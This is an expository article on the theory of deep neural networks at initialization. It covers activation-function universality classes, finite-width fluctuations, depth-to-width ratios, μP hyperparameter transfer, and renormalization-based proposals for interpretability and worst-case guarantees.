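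The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), passes the test only at K = 0, where its value is 1/2 and its slope is 1/4. The bias variance would then have to be −(1/2)²/(1/4)² = −4, which is impossible. Subtracting 1/2 fixes this by turning the sigmoid into a rescaled tanh. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is positive and curves upwards everywhere, so E[φφ″] is never zero. Subtracting ln 2 makes it pass through the origin, but a₁ is then positive and the signal eventually explodes.

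### Angles between inputs

ReLU preserves the size of a signal perfectly but loses the angle between two inputs faster than smooth functions do. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, proved that under He initialization the correlation c of two inputs approaches 1 as

1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2ℓ²),

whereas for a smooth function on the edge of chaos, with K* above zero,

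1 − c ≈ β/ℓ, with β = 2E[φ′(√K* z)²] / (K* E[φ″(√K* z)²]).

The kink in ReLU adds a (1 − c)^(3/2) term to the correlation map, where c is the correlation between two inputs. For nearby inputs, this term outweighs the (1 − c)² term of a smooth function, so correlations converge to 1 faster with ReLU. At layer 1,000, 1 − c is about 0.00004 for ReLU and 0.05 for a smooth function with β = 50.

For tanh, β grows without limit as the bias variance goes to zero along the edge, towards the book's critical point. At that point, K and the squared distance between nearby inputs both fall as 1/ℓ, so the angle between the inputs stays constant to leading order. The same is true of every odd function (φ(−z) = −φ(z)) in the K* = 0 class. For the other members, K still falls as 1/ℓ, but the exponent of the squared distance depends on φ₂ and φ₃, so only the exponent for signal size is universal across the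 class.

A small bias variance makes the signal very weak. Hayou and colleagues suggest compromising by choosing the bias variance that makes β about equal to the depth L. For tanh networks of 30, 50 and 200 layers on MNIST, their rule gives σ_b of 0.071, 0.030 and 0.022. A numerical search found best values of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The best initialization therefore moves towards the book's critical point as networks get deeper.

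*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* describes the edge of chaos as poorly trainable except at very small bias variance. But Bukva and colleagues successfully trained 100-layer tanh networks along the edge up to σ_w² of about 2.5, far from the endpoint. The evidence better supports using χ_∥ = 1 as a guide for very deep tanh networks than treating it as a general requirement.

### Does the classification predict which functions train best?

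Roberts, Yaida and Hanin conclude that Swish and GELU are worse than ReLU and recommend tanh to anyone who wants a smooth function. They base the ranking on how signals behave before training, so it needs to be tested on trained networks.

One such test provides partial support. Hayou and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers with 300 neurons each, initialized on the edge of chaos. Tanh reached a test accuracy of 97.2% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% and 37% for ReLU. ELU, which is z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 for negative ones, did slightly better than tanh on both datasets.

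Swish is a harder case for the book. An earlier paper, *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2018), compared it with ReLU on MNIST. The two were nearly equal with 5 layers, but with 40 layers Swish reached 97.1% accuracy and ReLU 91.5%.

The Swish settings listed in that paper satisfy χ_⊥ = 1 with K* between about 0.1 and 2, far below 14.3. In this range χ_∥ is above 1. It is about 1.10 at K* = 1, so a small deviation in signal variance grows by about 10% per layer. Swish still performed best, so the second condition seems to matter less at 40 layers than the book implies.

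In the 2018 experiments, tanh also failed to learn at 40 layers, which Hayou and colleagues blamed on vanishing gradients. Vanishing gradients would be odd in networks at the edge of chaos, and the same researchers later trained tanh networks five times as deep. The learning rate is a likelier cause. They used 0.001 with Adam in 2018, but when they searched over learning rates in 2019, about 0.00001 worked best with RMSProp, a similar optimizer. When activation functions are compared at a single learning rate, a tuning problem can easily look like a property of φ.

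Developers of large language models have not followed the book's advice either. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both released in 2025, use variants of SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma 3 uses a similar unit built on GELU. A SwiGLU unit computes two preactivations, u and v, and outputs Swish(u) · v.

This product does not fit the classification, which assumes that each neuron applies φ to one preactivation. The variance map is still easy to write down. If u and v are independent with variance K and there are no biases,

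K_next = σ_w² K E[Swish(√K z)²].

At any nonzero fixed point of this map, the slope is at least 2, so a small deviation in K at least doubles with every layer. A plain stack of such units would be unusable at large depth. Transformers can use them because normalization resets the size of the signal before each block and skip connections carry the signal past the block. The book's ranking addresses a problem that these models solve by other means, and it offers little guidance on which φ learns best in them.

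### Mixing functions from two classes

Since a₁ is negative for tanh and positive for Swish, a combination of the two might cancel it. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, assign each neuron Swish with probability p and tanh otherwise, and keep the assignment fixed. In a wide layer, E[φ²] is then simply the weighted average of its values for the two functions. Its K² coefficient is 3/16 for Swish and −2 for tanh, so the mixture has a₁ = 0 when

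(3/16)p = 2(1 − p), or p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91.

The prediction holds only for very small signals. In simulations with 20 layers of 500 neurons and an input variance of 1, the signal variance stayed flat when p was about 0.83. With an input variance of 0.05, the transition moved to about 0.89, closer to the prediction. A first-order correction gets the direction of the shift right, but its value of 0.60 at an input variance of 1 is much too low. The match with ReLU is also inexact, since the K³ coefficient is positive at the predicted transition and the signal still grows slowly.

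Lesser and Chowdhury then trained networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate p, closer to 0.83 on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST. However, these networks had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. By the paper's reasoning, a network much shallower than the correlation depth gains little from tuning p, so criticality is not an obvious explanation for the peak. A mixture of saturating and non-saturating neurons might help for some other reason.

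Mixtures near the transition also did well in a network with four hidden layers and half of its training labels randomized. They reached their best test accuracy sooner than mostly Swish networks and kept it longer than mostly tanh ones. Lesser and Chowdhury attribute this largely to the variety among neurons, which makes it harder for the network to memorize wrong labels. Separating that effect from criticality would require training deep networks across the transition.

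Their account of the half-stable class also differs from the book's. They write that a Swish network moves away from K = 0 and settles at a stable, finite fixed point. In the book, the fixed point at 14.3 occurs at different weight and bias variances and attracts signals only from below. With the settings that make K = 0 critical for Swish (σ_w² = 4 and no biases), the variance of large signals nearly doubles at every layer. In Lesser and Chowdhury's simulations, the variance grew without bound when Swish dominated, which fits the book better.

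### Other uses of the term "universality class"

Some physicists classify the transition between order and chaos itself. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) treats perfect correlation (c = 1) as an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave. Just inside the chaotic phase, the final value of 1 − c grows as a power of the distance from the edge, and the exponent defines the universality class.

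In this scheme the architecture matters more than φ. For fully connected networks with tanh, sin or another function from the book's K* = 0 class, the exponent is 1. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Simulations of such networks with few channels matched directed percolation, a standard model of random spread between neighbouring sites, such as water seeping through porous rock. Its exponent is about 0.28 for one-dimensional inputs and 0.58 for two-dimensional ones.

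The choice of φ still affects a constant κ, which equals 1/β in the notation of Hayou and colleagues. Tamai and colleagues found that, in a network of depth L, training slows if κL is too small and generalization suffers if it is too large. The earlier rule of setting β equal to the depth gives κL = 1.

Another classification uses avalanches, a term from neuroscience. In a network of finite width, K fluctuates from layer to layer, and an avalanche is a run of layers in which the signal stays above a threshold. At the critical point, avalanche size and duration both follow power-law distributions. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* estimated exponents of 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration from simulated tanh networks with 3,000 layers.

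*Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, 2025) derives values close to these, 4/3 and 3/2, by showing that the logarithm of K follows a random walk. The exponents depend on the slope of φ² at zero, 2φ(0)φ′(0). They are 4/3 and 3/2 if the slope is zero, and 3/2 and 2, as in directed percolation, if it is large enough. Every smooth function with φ(0) = 0 has zero slope, so tanh, Swish and GELU all fall into the random-walk class, although the book separates tanh from the other two.

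Ghavasieh confirmed both sets of exponents in simulations, but the evidence for the second set is weaker because the fourth-order polynomial specified for φ² is negative for some small negative inputs, and the square of a real-valued activation function cannot be negative.

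## Finite width, scaling and interpretability

In a layer of n neurons, the averages that mean-field theory treats as exact differ from their expected values by a relative amount of order 1/√n. At a width of 1,000 this error is only a few per cent, but each layer's error carries over to the next layer, which adds its own. The error at the output therefore depends on depth as well as width.

### Fluctuations that grow with depth

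Send one input through many random networks drawn from the same recipe. At finite width, the signal variance in a given layer differs from network to network. Let V/n be the variance of those differences. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* derives the recursion

V_next = χ_∥² V + σ_w⁴ (E[φ(√K z)⁴] − E[φ(√K z)²]²).

The first term carries forward fluctuations from earlier layers, and the second adds new ones. For ReLU at σ_w² = 2, χ_∥ is 1, so the earlier fluctuations do not decay. The two averages are 3K²/2 and K²/4, so each layer adds 4 × (3K²/2 − K²/4) = 5K². After L layers, the normalized fluctuation V/(nK²) is about 5L/n.

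For tanh at its critical point, each layer adds noise of only about 2K². Tanh also damps noise from earlier layers, because unusually large signals reach farther into its flat regions and shrink faster. The normalized fluctuation is therefore about (2/3)L/n.

In a network of 50 layers and width 1,000, these formulas give 0.25 for ReLU and 0.03 for tanh. The square roots of these values show that the signal variance in a single network typically differs from its expected value by about 50% for ReLU and 18% for tanh. The coefficients depend on φ, but the ratio L/n appears in both classes, so a width of 1,000 is large for a network of 10 layers but small for one of 1,000 layers.

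For tanh, the fluctuations also lower the average signal variance by a fraction of about L/(3n). The book corrects for this by raising the critical weight variance from 1 to 1 + 2/(3n). ReLU needs no such adjustment. As depth approaches width, tanh needs more and finer corrections, which soon become smaller than floating-point rounding error. The book concludes that nobody can tune such a network to criticality in practice.

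In tanh networks with nonzero biases, χ_∥ is below 1 on the edge of chaos, so V settles at a constant instead of growing with depth. But V describes only the size of one signal, and the distance between two signals keeps accumulating noise.

### The typical network and the average network

Caesar calculated how this noise affects the edge of chaos. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by a random factor, so the logarithm of that distance follows a random walk with one step per layer.

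Suppose the squared distance starts at 1 and each layer multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays at 1. But a typical network gets about as many of one factor as of the other, and 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so its squared distance shrinks by about 1% every two layers, to about 0.61 after 100 layers. A few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the average at 1.

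For a real network of width n, the average step is

ln χ_⊥ − A/n,

where A is about 1.7 for tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, and 2.5 for ReLU. The ReLU value is half the 5 in the book's formula, because the same noise is at work and the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity lies, on average, below the logarithm of its mean by about half the relative variance.

On the mean-field edge, ln χ_⊥ is zero, so the typical distance shrinks. In a tanh network of width 64, the squared distance falls by a factor of 14 over 100 layers, and the squared gradient falls by the same factor during backpropagation. Keeping both constant requires increasing the weight variance by about 8/n at this bias variance. The average over networks stays constant at a weight variance below the mean-field value, because rare networks with growing distances dominate the average.

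This explains a disagreement in earlier work. Grosvenor and Jefferson had calculated averages over networks as a series in depth over width, L/n, and found no shift of the critical point, while in simulations of single networks the transition occurred at larger weight variances. At a fixed depth, a shift of order 1/n looks like a small correction proportional to L/n, and it can be recognized as a shift only when depth is comparable to width.

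Caesar also trained tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons on MNIST for two epochs, using 100 networks for each initialization rule. LeCun's rule, which sets σ_w² to 1 with no biases, gave a mean test accuracy of 71.3%. Starting on the mean-field edge gave 89.3%, and correcting that edge for width gave 90.3%. The last two figures do not differ significantly, so the width correction accounts for little of the gain. Most of the gain comes from choosing a good position along the edge and from scaling the first layer so that the signal starts at its steady size. Caesar's rule for the position resembles that of Hayou and colleagues, but its target for β is about half the depth instead of the full depth.

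Orthogonal weights helped these narrow networks more than correcting the initialization for width did. They stretch every vector by the same factor, so only φ makes the distance fluctuate, and the edge of chaos moves about a quarter as far. With orthogonal weights, networks of the same depth and width reached about 95.5% with or without the width correction.

### A preferred depth-to-width ratio

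The book goes further and derives a best value for L/n. In an infinitely wide network, the neurons of a layer are independent of one another. At finite width they share the fluctuations of the layers below, so observing one group of neurons reveals something about another. Mutual information measures how much. For groups of m₁ and m₂ neurons in the last layer, with r = L/n and ν standing for the coefficient 5 or 2/3, the book finds

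I ≈ (m₁m₂/8) ν²r² − (m₁m₂(20 + 3m₁ + 3m₂)/48) ν³r³.

The first term makes the information grow with depth, and the second eventually reverses the growth. Setting the derivative to zero, and dividing an output layer of n_L neurons into two equal halves, gives the optimal ratio

r* = 4 / ((20 + 3n_L) ν).

For a classifier with ten outputs, r* is 0.016 for ReLU and 0.12 for tanh, which correspond to 16 and 120 layers at width 1,000. An appendix extends the calculation to residual networks.

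The book treats r* as the boundary between networks that are usefully deep and networks too deep to train. It justifies maximizing mutual information by analogy with unsupervised learning, where some methods train a network to maximize the mutual information between its representations. But the book calculates the information between neurons in a randomly initialized network before any training, and it finds the maximum using the first two terms of a series.

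Experiments do not support r* as a limit on training. The deep ReLU networks that Hayou and colleagues trained successfully on MNIST had a ratio L/n about 40 times the optimum for ten outputs. The formula also gives implausible depths when the number of outputs, n_L, is large. With 50,000 outputs, roughly the vocabulary of a language model, it puts the optimal depth at less than one layer even at a width of 10,000. The scaling of the noise with L/n is much better supported than this optimum.

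### How wide networks learn features

During training, the hidden layers of a useful network come to respond to features of the data, such as edges and faces in photographs. The book calls this representation learning and finds that it does not happen in its infinitely wide networks.

This happens because the output weights start at order 1/√n. If every neuron in the last hidden layer shifts by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by about √n · δ. A shift of order 1/√n is therefore enough to fit the data, and it vanishes as the width grows, so training an infinitely wide network only finds the best way to combine features fixed by the random initial weights.

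At finite width the shifts are small but nonzero, and their effect grows with L/n. The book reaches the same conclusion for Bayesian learning, which replaces gradient descent with a calculation of how probable each setting of the weights is, given the data. There, the data change the expected hidden representations only at finite width. Because neurons share noise, an unusually large preactivation in one also makes large ones more likely in the others. The book compares this to Hebbian learning, the idea that biological neurons strengthen their connections when they are active together.

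Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, concludes that the depth-to-width ratio L/n should be small but not zero. If it is too large, individual networks deviate far from criticality, and if it is zero, the hidden layers learn nothing.

The second half of that conclusion depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with width. In 2021, Yang and Hu introduced a different scaling called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. Its output weights start at order 1/n, so a shift of δ in every hidden neuron changes the output by only about δ. Fitting the data therefore requires shifts that do not shrink with width. As a result, the network learns features even when it is infinitely wide, so a nonzero L/n is not the only way to get representation learning. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), the lack of feature learning in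 the older limit motivated μP.

### Settings that carry over to larger networks

Training a large network is expensive, so engineers would like to find good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Roberts expected that once theorists understood the effects of width and depth, properly defined hyperparameters would be numbers of order one that suit networks of many sizes.

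μP achieves much of this for width. It keeps the preactivations at a stable size at initialization, as the σ_w²/n rule of mean-field theory does, and adds conditions on how they change during training. Random weights have random signs, so a sum of n of them partly cancels and grows only as √n. Updates line up with the signal, so their effects add up and grow as n. With Adam, which takes steps of similar size for every weight, the learning rate of the hidden layers therefore has to fall as 1/n, which is the rule *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives.

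In experiments, several groups have found that the best learning rate carries over from narrow to wide networks under μP. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves this for linear networks, which have no φ, with the first and last layers held fixed. However, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μP's benefit appears mainly early in training, unless engineers also adjust weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step.

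Hyperparameters are harder to transfer across depth than across width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result that the largest safe learning rate falls with depth L as L^(−3/2), so going from 10 layers to 100 means dividing it by about 32. The paper adds that extra layers change the number of paths through a network, the statistics of its normalization layers and the way residual contributions build up.

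For residual networks, researchers disagree about when settings carry over across depth. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds that they agree only about networks that scale each block's contribution by 1/L, and warns that the blocks in these networks may learn less varied features. Yang and Schoenholz found that σ_w² must fall as 1/L, which amounts to scaling each block by roughly 1/√L. Because this scaling already keeps signals and gradients stable at initialization, choosing between 1/√L and 1/L requires a theory of training.

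*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which trains networks to approximate particle-physics calculations, tunes a small network under μP and then increases its width and depth together, keeping L/n fixed. The learning rate transferred to the larger networks, but the paper does not rely on transfer for regularization settings.

As engineers add data, parameters and computing power, the loss (the error that training minimizes) often falls as a power law, known as a scaling law. Criticality also produces power laws, such as the 1/ℓ decay of K for tanh, but these describe random networks and follow from the shape of φ, whereas the exponent of a scaling law describes trained networks and depends on their data. The work on hyperparameter transfer shows no link between criticality and measured scaling-law exponents.

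### Renormalization as a tool for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a trained network arrives at its outputs, which they cannot learn from a theory of random weights alone. Two networks with the same shape and initialization have the same phase diagram and the same L/n, even if one is trained to find tumours and the other to read traffic signs. They differ in the weights that training produced.

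Some researchers hope that the theory's methods will be more useful here than its results. *Renormalization Redux*, a forum post from early 2025, argues that neural networks resemble large collections of shallow, randomly interacting heuristics more than exact programs. Field theory, the branch of physics that the book draws on, describes systems with many interacting parts. It starts from a limit without interactions, which for networks is infinite width, and adds interactions in powers of 1/n. Renormalization then removes the details that do not matter at a chosen scale.

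In the comments below the post, one of its two authors concedes that nearly Gaussian models capture only correlations in the data, and calls it an accident that such models can learn MNIST. The author suggests a more modest first use for them, which is to describe the behaviour that is always left over when researchers explain a network in terms of separate features. A Gaussian model could describe this behaviour better than a single error score does.

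One commenter used a thought experiment about a tiger to raise a deeper problem. Suppose scientists had a complete chemical record of the animal, divided into small cells of space whose positions had been scrambled. Field theory might recover the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but the commenter questioned whether it could find the organs. The worry is that the method assumes all parts of a trained network are much alike, as they are at initialization. The author replied that physicists already handle some uneven systems. In a semiconductor, they can treat the nearest impurities one by one and average over the distant ones. An interpretation of a network might likewise describe a few circuits in detail and average over the rest. The author did not explain how to find those circuits, which is the main difficulty the tiger example raises.

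Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, turned the idea into a research agenda. They start from the weaknesses of existing tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once. A larger autoencoder may split one "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein and Turing, and the method doesn't determine which level of detail is right. Current tools also can't guarantee that the details they leave out are harmless. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because dangerous behaviour might depend on a small detail.

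Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that any change to a network that leaves its coarse description the same will alter a chosen behaviour by at most a stated amount. Physicists can prove such statements for some systems, largely because distant parts of those systems interact weakly. Networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. In a transformer, for example, attention lets any token directly influence every later one.

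The agenda also differs from the book. Greenspan and colleagues regard width and initialization variance as settings that select a broad regime, and do not expect either to be the scale along which a network organizes its features. They see no fundamental reason for networks to have the fixed points that produce universality in physics, and do not expect universality or criticality to hold in general.

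*Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) treats a fully connected network and its training together as a renormalization of the data, with the resulting features in the layer just before the output. It assumes that the data come from a restricted family of probability distributions and that training uses simulated annealing, a randomized search. Neither assumption holds for real networks, which engineers train by gradient descent on data such as text and photographs.

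Greenspan and colleagues expect the first guarantees to come from toy models. For larger networks, they suggest disturbing the supposedly irrelevant features and checking that the behaviour of interest hardly changes. This test could expose a bad coarse description, but a description that passes could still fail under a rare disturbance that nobody tried. Such rare failures are the reason for wanting a worst-case guarantee.
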